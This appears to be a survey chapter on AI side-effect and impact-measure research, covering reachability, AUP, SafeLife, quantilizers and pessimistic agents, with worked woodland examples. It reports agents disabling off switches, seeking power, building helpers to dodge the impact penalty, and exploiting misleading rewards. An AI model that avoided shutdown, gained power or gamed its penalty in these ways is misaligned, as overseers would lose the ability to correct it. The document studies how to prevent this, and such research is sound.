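They tested it in the Box test, a version of the Sushi test, a room with a vase on the shortest path, and puzzles in which the agent collects coins among boxes that it can push into corners. For comparison, one agent got a reward for being able to return to its starting state. The table gives the average number of times per episode that each agent interfered (in Sushi) or caused a side effect (in the other tests):

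| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-coin puzzle | Three-coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, approximated | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The agent rewarded for being able to return did badly in the coin puzzles because collecting a coin is irreversible. Once it collected the first coin, it lost its extra reward and had no reason to be careful with the boxes. The approximate version, which uses a small neural network, handled the largest puzzle but still caused about a third as many side effects there as an agent with no extra reward.

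Unlike the 2018 paper, this one recommends comparing the agent's effects with what would have happened if it had never acted. In its example, an agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and an inaction rollout, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no incentive to go back and close the door. With the recommended baseline, it still has a reason to do so.

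Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, but a desirable one. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), discusses the tradeoff between penalising delayed effects and avoiding harmful offsetting in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. The 2020 paper suggests using the task reward to distinguish desirable offsetting from harmful offsetting. If the agent earns a reward for every moment the rescued vase is intact, and not just for lifting it off the belt, it has a reason not to put it back. This seems reasonable, since the designer has to specify the task anyway, but it requires the designer to notice that a one-off reward would be a mistake.

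Chance causes another difficulty. Suppose a person is about to enter a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone if the vase is going to fall, and should not break the vase itself if it isn't. It would therefore have to know whether the vase would have fallen without its involvement. A simulation can replay the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

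### Harm relative to a reference action

A designer can also penalise only changes for the worse. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count an action as harmful to someone if it leaves that person worse off than a chosen reference action would have. In their example, four patients each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Operating every time gives the best total outcome, 30, but is worse for the patient than medication in half the cases. Operating only at the first decision lowers the total to 29 but halves the rate of harm.

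The harm rate of action $a$ relative to reference action $a'$, for people in state $x$, is

$$HR(x;a,a') = P\big(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid x\big),$$

where $Y(a)$ is the outcome a person would have after action $a$. The agent maximises the total of $Y(a) - \beta\,HR(x;a,a')$ over time.

Like Avery and colleagues, Li and colleagues cannot observe both outcomes for the same patient, so they assume that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and its result. They also have to assume a correlation $\rho$ between a patient's two possible outcomes, which they cannot estimate from the records. Suppose surgery is better by 1 on average, and both outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The harm rate is then about 24% if $\rho$ is 0, 16% if it is 0.5, and zero if it is 1. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for $\rho$.

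They applied the method to the records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. With $\rho = 0$, the estimates were:

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| Best outcome, ignoring harm | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Harm penalty, $\beta = 3$ | 5.32 | 12.2% |
| Harm penalty, $\beta = 7$ | 5.10 | 6.5% |

The larger penalty cut the harm rate by about three quarters and reduced the average outcome by 16%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the harms are, but the harm rate counts a slight loss and a fatal one equally. Li and colleagues also describe a version that penalises the expected size of the loss.

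The difference is large in the woodland. In the original figures, clearing was worth 25, and keeping was worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. If keeping is the reference action, clearing does harm 10% of the time. Clearing is better by 6 on average, so a penalty on the harm rate prevents it only if $\beta$ is above 60. The expected loss from clearing is $0.1 \times 75 = 7.5$, so a penalty on expected loss prevents it if $\beta$ is above 0.8. Neither penalty counts the 15 that the manager gives up by keeping an ordinary wood, because by definition the reference action can't do harm.

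This method needs a score for every outcome, so the agent must still evaluate them all. Reachability requires no such scores, so it is more useful to an agent for which evaluating outcomes is impractical.

### Whether measuring change requires values

Even so, someone has to decide what counts as a different state. If the woodland manager's model records the position of every fallen leaf, raking a path makes a vast number of states unreachable. Replacing the oaks with spruces doesn't count as a change at all if the model records only the number of trees. Neither model would protect what the villagers care about, and a designer would have to know what that is to see the problem.

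Naiff and Goel discuss a case in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, this is a far larger impact than killing everyone. Contributors to the LessWrong discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* raised the same problem on a smaller scale. Any computer that does important work gives off heat, which moves air molecules and eventually alters the weather. If a measure treated all physical differences alike, such effects would make up almost all of the impact it recorded. One contributor suspected that excluding them would take as much human input as teaching the AI human values, in which case the designer could teach it those values and drop the penalty.

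Ignoring everything the agent cannot predict would exclude most of these effects, as Armstrong and Levinstein intended, but another contributor warned that the agent might then cause unpredictable effects on purpose. Limiting what the agent can perceive has a similar drawback. An agent that can't detect air molecules won't try to preserve their positions, but it may also fail to notice poisonous gas.

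The same contributor accepted that a useful measure probably cannot be completely neutral about values, but replied that it only has to be easier to specify than everything people want. RLSP, the algorithm that inferred from an unbroken vase that Alice wanted it intact, learned something like an impact measure without querying her.

Naiff and Goel give several reasons to expect that impact is easier to learn than value. The measure has to be accurate mainly for small changes, because the agent should avoid large ones anyway. Overestimating an impact makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous. A rough indicator is often enough, since anything that made the Moon disappear would also affect many things people care about. People also agree more about impact than about value. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was drastic, but not about whether it was good.

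Naiff and Goel suggest that when people disagree about impact, a change should count as large if anyone considers it large. This is safe, but it may leave little that the agent is allowed to do. If one villager is attached to the fallen leaves, the manager can't rake the path. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, quoted in the LessWrong discussion, expects this kind of tradeoff in general. He thinks it is hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful work.

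The objection shows that a measure must use some knowledge of values, but it can still need considerably less than a full evaluation would. The manager has to know that oaks, bluebells and clean water matter, but not how much of one is worth how much of another. However, if nobody thinks to include the lichens in its model, it will not be penalised for destroying them.

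## Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

A woodland manager whose model leaves out lichens may still spare them by accident. Felling the trees they grow on would make it harder to produce timber, gather nuts or shelter deer. If the manager were penalized for reducing its ability to do these things, it would leave the trees standing, and the lichens would survive.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), an impact measure based on preserving an agent's ability to pursue other goals. In the paper's scenario, designers give an agent a reward function, notice a mistake and correct it. The correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the corrected goal requires. For example, a factory robot that has smashed an expensive machine can't use it once someone fixes the robot's goal. Nobody can list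 everything that the right goal includes, but an act that makes many goals harder to achieve has probably made the right one harder too.

### The penalty

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. They need not include the right one, and the designer can even draw them at random. For each auxiliary goal $i$, the agent learns the Q-value $Q_i(s,a)$, which measures how well it could pursue that goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Writing $\varnothing$ for the no-op, the penalty is

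$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards. AUP therefore divides it by a scale, which is usually the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals after a no-op:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $R$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Suppose a robot with three auxiliary goals can take a shortcut that breaks a vase or a careful route around it, and treat each route as a single action:

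| | No-op | Shortcut | Careful route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Q-value for goal 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Q-value for goal 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Q-value for goal 3 | 6 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Scaled penalty | 0 | 0.375 | 0.02 |

The shortcut changes the Q-values by 6, 0 and 3, for a total of 9, and dividing by 24 gives 0.375. The careful route scores higher than the shortcut once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.56. Doing nothing scores higher than the careful route only if $\lambda$ is above about 38.

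Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) proved in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that actions the agent can easily reverse carry only a light penalty. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within $k$ steps, then the value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.996, such a goal can be worth up to 250, but its value can differ by at most 1 between states one step apart and by at most about 10 between states ten steps apart. This bound doesn't apply to breaking a vase, because the agent can't get back to the state where the vase was whole.

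### Five grid worlds

The 2019 paper tested AUP in five small grid worlds, each lasting at most 20 steps:

- **Crate:** the direct path pushes a crate into a corner for good.
- **Pedestrian:** a person paces back and forth across the direct path, and the agent may bump into them.
- **Off switch:** the agent will shut down before it reaches its goal unless it disables the switch within two steps. The best result is to leave the switch alone and fail the task.
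- **Vase:** the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and should not put it back afterwards.
- **Pallet:** a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent should let it arrive.

Most of the AUP agents had a perfect model of the world and could look nine steps ahead. They used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and a $\lambda$ of 0.67. Turner and colleagues also changed one design choice at a time:

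| Agent | Crate | Pedestrian | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| AUP | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| AUP, looking one step ahead | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| AUP, penalising losses only | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
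| AUP, never-acted baseline | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Relative reachability | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

In these tests, relative reachability used the never-acted baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests too if it used AUP's baseline and also penalized gains. So the table is evidence for those two choices, but not for measuring goals instead of states.

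Using goals requires far fewer calculations than comparing every pair of states. AUP needs Q-values only for the auxiliary goals, and in the crate test about five were enough. If the values of different goals were unrelated, the designers would have had to draw an enormous number of goals before one resembled "leave the crate alone".

### Why gains in ability count

The penalty covers gains in the agent's ability to pursue other goals, as well as losses, because people must be able to correct the agent. An agent that escapes shutdown can pursue almost any goal better than one that has been switched off, so a penalty on losses alone gives it no reason to accept shutdown. Penalising both gains and losses gives it a reason, and also discourages it from switching itself off when nobody has asked it to.

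The agent that looked only one step ahead still disabled the switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.996. This goal is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch and 249 after a single no-op, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore just 1. With an inaction rollout, the agent compares the two cases several no-ops later, when it is either running, with the goal worth 250, or off, with the goal worth 0, so the penalty before scaling is 250.

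The penalty on gains also discourages power-seeking. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and proves that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would therefore probably still have a reason to gain power, some of which it might take from people. If an agent managing a woodland bought up the surrounding farms, it would become better at nearly every auxiliary goal, so AUP would penalise the purchase even if the designer had not anticipated it.

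### SafeLife

A grid world with a few dozen states can produce few surprises. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. They thought AUP needed further research before it could work in large, changing worlds like SafeLife, which has billions of states.

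The 2020 paper addressed the challenge using an agent that moves around a grid, creating and destroying cells. The agent earns rewards for building grey patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Its reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. The side effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern adds about 4 to the score.

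Random rewards for billions of separate states would have been too hard to learn about, so Turner and colleagues generated an auxiliary goal in another way:

1. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps.
2. A neural network learned to compress each view of the game into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward.
3. The agent spent a million steps learning Q-values for this reward.
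4. It then trained on the task for 3.9 million steps, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody chose the auxiliary reward for its meaning or told the agent about green cells. The table compares AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm and no penalty:

| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy version | Higher | 28% as many |
| Building, with more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
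| Building, while new cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% as many |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% as many |

A simpler penalty counted every cell that differed from the starting state. It caused fewer side effects than AUP when removing red cells and when building among more green cells, but it earned less reward on every task. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. Another version of AUP took its auxiliary reward from a random combination of what was on the screen. It removed 48% of the side effects in the task with random new cells but made little difference in the other tasks, so the choice of auxiliary reward affects how well AUP works.

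Surprisingly, AUP sometimes raised the reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn. If so, the benefit might not carry over to an agent that already plays perfectly. They also could not explain why one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, when the much smaller crate test had needed about five.

The size of the effect varied between experiments. In a separate comparison of settings on the easy building task, standard AUP caused just over half as many side effects as the unpenalised agent, compared with 28% in the main comparison. The main comparison also tested agents on the levels they had trained on. When every training level was new, side effects rose, but AUP still caused fewer than the unpenalised agent did.

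### Helpers and small steps

None of these agents could build another agent. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* that an agent can often build a helper without triggering the penalty. The helper can then grow very powerful and remake the world, still without triggering it.

Suppose the woodland manager has auxiliary Q-values of 10, 8 and 6. It builds a helper that will cover the county with spruce to produce timber. The helper is also designed to ensure that the manager would still achieve exactly 10, 8 or 6 if it ever took up one of its auxiliary goals. The manager's own ability to pursue those goals never changes, so it receives no penalty.

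Naiff and Goel conclude that a helper can be used to avoid a limit on gaining ability, but not a limit on losing it. If the helper's plantation made the manager worse at its auxiliary goals, the penalty would count that loss. The manager must also give up control of the helper, since otherwise the helper's actions count as the manager's own. Naiff and Goel consider these restrictions too loose to stop an agent from gaining power, and point out that it could persuade a person to do the work instead. Measures that compare states of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of facts, avoid the problem because they count a change regardless of who makes it.

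AUP has this weakness because it measures what the agent can do, not what people can do. If the manager fences off the wood and keeps the key, its own abilities stay the same while the villagers lose their walks. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner said that a robot's abilities are much easier to specify than a person's. If people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, then people's losses are limited. For instance, the villagers could tell the manager to open the gate. But this argument depends on the manager obeying them, and a powerful helper could stop doing so.

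An agent can't avoid the penalty for losses by taking many small steps. If the manager halves its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal, the scaled penalty is 0.5, and halving it again adds another 0.5, for a total of 1. Doing both at once would have incurred a penalty of only 0.75.

The penalty can be small even for a large gain in what the agent controls, because a Q-value already includes whatever the agent could go on to acquire. Suppose the Q-value for an auxiliary goal is 100 if a manager owns a sawmill and 20 if it can never get one. If the manager can acquire a sawmill in ten steps, and its discount factor is 0.996, the Q-value is already about 96 before it starts. The ten steps together add only about 4, so the manager incurs little penalty. Simulating several steps of inaction solves the problem if the opportunity would lapse during those steps, as it did with the off switch, but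 not if the sawmill stays on sale.

Turner suggested in the interview that a designer might penalise large increases in the agent's ability to achieve its main goal. The penalty would also cover a helper that worked towards that goal. But if the manager could build the helper at any time, the manager's Q-value would already include most of what the helper could do, as with the sawmill. Turner was inclined to think there was no clean solution of this kind.

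### When the true goal arrives later

The 2019 experiments did not establish what problem AUP was solving. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) described a candidate problem as an assistance game in which the human reveals the true reward function at a random time. Until then, the agent has only its prior over reward functions. A restaurant is in a similar position when it prepares ingredients before knowing what its first customer will order.

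Turner and colleagues proved that the best policy balances two things: the average reward while the agent waits, and its ability to pursue the range of possible goals once it knows which is right. If the human reveals the goal with probability $p$ at each step, the agent should act as if its reward were

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,E\big[V^*_R(s)\big],$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $\bar R(s)$ is the average of the possible rewards in state $s$, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the most the agent could earn from there if $R$ were the true reward.

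Suppose the villagers are equally likely to want pasture or woodland, and will eventually tell the manager which. If they want pasture, cleared land is worth 4 a year and the wood nothing. If they want woodland, the wood is worth 2 a year and cleared land nothing. So while the manager waits, cleared land is worth 2 a year on average and the wood only 1.

With a discount factor of 0.9, if the wood is still there when the villagers announce their choice, the manager can clear it for a value of 36 or keep it for a value of 20, depending on the answer, which averages 28. If the manager has already cleared the wood, it gets 40 or nothing, which averages 20. Keeping the wood is therefore better when $(1-p) + 28p$ exceeds $2(1-p) + 20p$, that is, when $p$ is above one ninth.

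The result justifies keeping options open only if the agent will be corrected. It does not justify AUP's penalty on gaining ability, because extra ability is always desirable in this model. There, the human reveals the goal whatever the agent does, but a real agent might use its extra ability to avoid being corrected. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and that they have not derived AUP or any other existing method as a solution to the game.

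Turner and colleagues tested how well attainable utility preservation (AUP) keeps an agent able to pursue a new goal. In two grid worlds, one with a crate and one with a pedestrian, they gave an AUP agent and an unpenalised agent a new goal after ten steps. The AUP agent did better on 78% of 1,000 random goals in the crate world but on only 49% in the pedestrian world, and Turner and colleagues were unsure why. It did far better in both worlds when the new goal penalised the side effect, which was pushing the crate or bumping into the pedestrian. When the new goal rewarded the side effect instead, the AUP agent did only slightly worse, because it could still cause the side effect after receiving the goal.

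### Choosing the penalty weight

In the vase example, the agent preferred the careful route once $\lambda$ exceeded 0.56. If that route's reward had been 0.5 instead of 0.8, the threshold would have been 1.41. The right weight therefore depends on how much of the task is worth giving up to protect everything else, which is the sort of judgement AUP was meant to avoid.

If the penalty weight $\lambda$ is too high, the agent won't do its task. In the grid worlds where reaching the goal ended the episode, the agent could not pursue any auxiliary goal afterward, so the scaled penalty for finishing was 1. The task reward was also 1, so no agent with $\lambda$ above 1 ever finished. In SafeLife, a final weight of 0.5 made the agent more conservative than the usual 0.1 did, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

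The 2019 paper loosely interprets $\lambda$ as how far the designer suspects the task reward is wrong. The 2022 game gives a more exact interpretation, because its solution can also be written as a reward with a penalty for lost ability, weighted by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent learns the true goal at the next step. A one-in-ten chance gives a weight of about 0.11, and an even chance gives 1. As $p$ approaches zero, the weight also falls to zero, because an agent that nobody will ever correct gains nothing by staying ready for correction. Turner's thesis states that the weight grows without limit in this case, but that is an algebra mistake.

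This formula can't be used directly to set $\lambda$ in AUP, because AUP's penalty has a different form. The self-adjusting weight in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026) depends on observed losses, rising after a harmful action and falling after safe ones. This method suits small, frequent harms. It is less suited to irreversible ones, such as clearing an ancient wood, because the weight rises only after the harm is done.

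### Turner's doubts

By the time of the interview, Turner still saw a practical use for AUP in robots that work among breakable things, but had become less hopeful that it could make very powerful AI safe. Even if someone found the right weight, companies would be under pressure to allow their systems a little more impact than their competitors did. With many companies deciding separately, Turner expected at least one to go too far.

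AUP also has trouble in emergencies. If a fire is spreading and the manager has time to save either the old oaks or the nesting site, but not both, it needs to know which matters more. It can't learn that by comparing each choice with a no-op.

Another doubt is that an agent trained on the reward AUP specifies may end up pursuing something else. The 2022 paper makes the same point in an appendix, arguing that a formal description of a cautious agent does not explain how to train one and that training is the harder problem.

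Finally, AUP only makes sense if people go on to correct the agent. Turner agreed in the interview that without correction, an AUP agent would keep pursuing its flawed goal in a more modest way.

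## Staying close to familiar actions: quantilizers and pessimistic planning

A designer who penalises change has to decide which changes count, whereas other designs limit how the agent chooses, without measuring its effects. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues use the term "mild optimization" for pursuing a goal "without trying too hard". A mild optimiser stops once it has achieved its goal fairly well, instead of using more resources to look for the best possible score.

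Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the best-known design of this kind, the quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, weighted, for example, by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction $q$, and draws one at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) calls this a compromise between a human and an agent that maximises expected utility.

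Suppose foresters would be equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans for the woodland. With $q = 0.01$, the manager rates all the plans and picks one at random from the ten it rates highest. With $q = 1$, it imitates the foresters, and as $q$ approaches zero, it comes closer to always picking the plan it rates highest.

### The guarantee

Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in ordinary behaviour and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction $q$ and scales up the rest to fill the gap, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

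$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[c].$$

If one ordinary plan in a million would ruin the valley's water supply, a manager with $q = 0.01$ has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan. This limit holds even if nobody knows which plans are disastrous or what the disaster would be, so the method suits an agent whose values are costly to evaluate. A maximiser, by contrast, will certainly choose a disastrous plan if its estimates rank that plan first.

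The risk reaches the bound only if all the disastrous plans are among the best-rated 1%. If disasters were unrelated to ratings, the risk would stay at one in a million. But Goodhart's law gives some reason to expect disastrous plans to be rated highly.

To keep every possible harm within $1/q$ times its ordinary level, an agent cannot make any action more than $1/q$ times as likely as usual. A quantilizer raises the probability of the best-rated actions to this limit, so no other way of choosing achieves a higher average rating under the same constraint.

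Suppose the ratings of ordinary plans follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one plan in a million is disastrous:

| $q$ | Average rating of the chosen plan | Highest possible risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | Certain |

Accepting ten times the risk raises the average rating by 1.75 the first time but by only 0.7 the third time.

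A smaller $q$ also requires more evaluation. An agent can roughly approximate a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ by drawing 100 ordinary plans and taking the best-rated. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the 100, so it is at most 100 times as likely as in ordinary behaviour, and the same bound holds. But if an expert needs 109 minutes to review each plan, as in the GDPval figures, choosing one takes about 180 hours. An agent that has time for only ten reviews must stay closer to ordinary behaviour. The time needed for evaluation therefore does produce caution in this design, provided ordinary behaviour is itself safe.

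### Many choices in a row

The guarantee covers a single choice. If the agent makes $T$ choices separately, each action can be up to $1/q$ times as likely as before, so a particular sequence of actions can be up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely.

Suppose the wood has six plots, and each year the manager decides whether to fell one of them. Ordinary foresters would fell any given plot 10% of the time, independently of the others. Losing one plot does little harm, but losing all six destroys the wood. Ordinary foresters would fell all six only one time in a million. Felling always has the higher rating because it brings in money. With $q = 0.1$, the top tenth of ordinary behaviour each year consists entirely of felling, so the manager is certain to fell every plot and destroy the wood.

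If the manager instead treated each six-year plan as a single action, the chance of felling all six plots would be at most 1 in 100,000. But the number of possible plans doubles with each yearly decision, from 64 plans for six years to over a billion for thirty.

Choosing separately does no extra damage if the harms add up. Over the six years, ordinary foresters would fell 0.6 plots on average and the manager fells 6, ten times as many, which the original bound allows. The danger comes from harms that depend on a combination of actions, and a designer may not know in advance which combinations are harmful.

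### Where the ordinary actions come from

The base distribution has to be safe already. If one forester in five would drain the bog at the edge of the wood, a manager with $q = 0.1$ might drain it every time, because quantilizing can make an action up to ten times as likely, and ten times one in five exceeds 1.

Nobody has a complete list of the things a sensible person might do, so a designer could instead draw actions from a generative model, such as a language model trained to imitate human writing. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that such a model might play the part of a deceptive AI pretending to be a very capable and good human biologist. As $q$ falls, the quantilizer draws on rarer and more powerful characters, which are further from the good human actions the designer trusted.

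An older worry is that an agent content with "good enough" might build a maximiser, since a maximiser would surely do well enough. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid this if building a maximiser is very unusual under the base distribution. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* describes a related objection, that an agent which sometimes picks worse-rated actions at random has an incentive to rewrite itself to stop doing so.

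But self-rewriting is also an action, so the same bound applies. If one ordinary action in a million is such a rewrite, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it at each decision. The risk is small for a single decision, but over 10,000 decisions the bounds add up to 1 and no longer rule anything out.

### Carey's tests

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilizing offers the best guarantee. In his model, an action's true value is its stated reward $U$ plus an implicit reward, which is whatever the designer left out. He assumes that ordinary behaviour loses no more than $k$ on average through the implicit part. If the implicit part can lower the value of an action but never raise it, the quantilizer's true value is at least

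$$E_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

With the normally distributed ratings above and $k = 0.05$, this guarantee is −0.05 for imitation, about 1.25 for $q = 0.1$ and about −2.3 for $q = 0.01$. So some selection improves the guarantee, but too much makes it worse than imitation's.

The result changes if the omitted part can also raise value without limit. Suppose half of all ordinary plans have hidden gains of 100 and the other half have hidden losses of 100, so the average is zero. If the plans with hidden losses have slightly higher ratings, a quantilizer will choose only those and lose 100 every time. When hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. When only the losses have a limit, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximisation. This matters for actions with large and unpredictable consequences, which may include many of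 the actions people most want help with.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a misleading reward:

- **Mountain Car:** a car has to reach a finish line on a hill, but the reward is for how far right it is at each moment.
- **Hopper:** a one-legged robot has to hop forward, but the reward is for leaning forward.
- **Video Pinball:** the reward is the game score, which a player can run up by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

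The maximisers exploited all three rewards. The Hopper maximiser leaned forward and fell over. Each quantilizer learned from the best-scoring fraction of a set of human attempts, and the quantilizers did better than the maximisers at every task. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better than plain imitation in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

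The theory guaranteed a result only in Video Pinball, because the bumper trick there could only lower the true score. The theory assumes the agent knows the base distribution, but these agents had to learn it from examples. The Video Pinball data contained only 380 games, so the best 1% was about four games. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

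### Planning for the worst plausible world

An agent can also be cautious about its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that considers many world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. It gives each one a probability and updates these by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a number $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among them:

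$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu,$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it has kept and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true.

Suppose the woodland manager has three models, and keeping the wood is worth 0.5 under each of them:

| Model | Probability | Value of clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing is harmless | 70% | 0.8 |
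| Clearing causes some erosion | 25% | 0.6 |
| Clearing causes a landslide | 5% | 0 |

Clearing is worth 0.71 on average, so an agent that maximises expected value clears the wood. With $\beta = 0.9$, the manager keeps only the first two models. Clearing is then worth at least 0.6, so the manager still clears the wood. With $\beta = 0.96$, it also has to include the landslide model, so it keeps the wood.

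A very pessimistic agent might never try anything, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a person, who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step the agent picks one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor choose if this result beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if every option has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero.

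### Respecting precedent

The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, and suppose the agent's world-models are rich enough to detect it. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause $E$ is then at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model $\mu$, which must be one of the agent's hypotheses. The proof uses a second model, $\mu_E$, that matches the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The number $c_E$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$.

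Until $E$ happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent always keeps $\mu_E$ in its set. Causing $E$ then has a worst case of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor, even if the designer never described $E$ or thought of it.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, because this raises the probability of the true model. If that probability rose to one half, a $\beta$ of 0.999995 would be enough.

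The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones. A sufficiently pessimistic manager would avoid being the first to cure ash disease for the same reason it would avoid being the first to flood the village. Every action is unprecedented in some detail, but the agent can still act if its prior favours simple models. Under such a prior, a model that predicts ruin after some elaborate and specific event has too little probability to enter the set.

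It follows that, with the same probability, causing $E$ is not instrumentally useful to the agent, because no plan that involves $E$ has a worst case above zero. For instance, if nobody has ever disabled the off switch, the agent has no incentive to disable it.

Cohen and Hutter wondered whether a very pessimistic agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor, and they give an example in which it does not. A mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0.5. However high $\beta$ is, the agent learns that heads earns more reward and chooses it more than half the time. An observer trying to tell whether the choices come from a fair coin or a slightly biased one would probably never become 99% sure of bias by watching the mentor, but is certain to eventually by watching the agent.

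The example is consistent with the theorem even though the observer's becoming sure is an unprecedented event, because the theorem allows the mentor to cause the event. With $\beta$ close to 1, the agent will probably avoid the final toss that convinces the observer, and the mentor will make that toss instead. Similarly, a manager might fell trees until felling one more would make the slope collapse, and then hand over to a forester who didn't know this.

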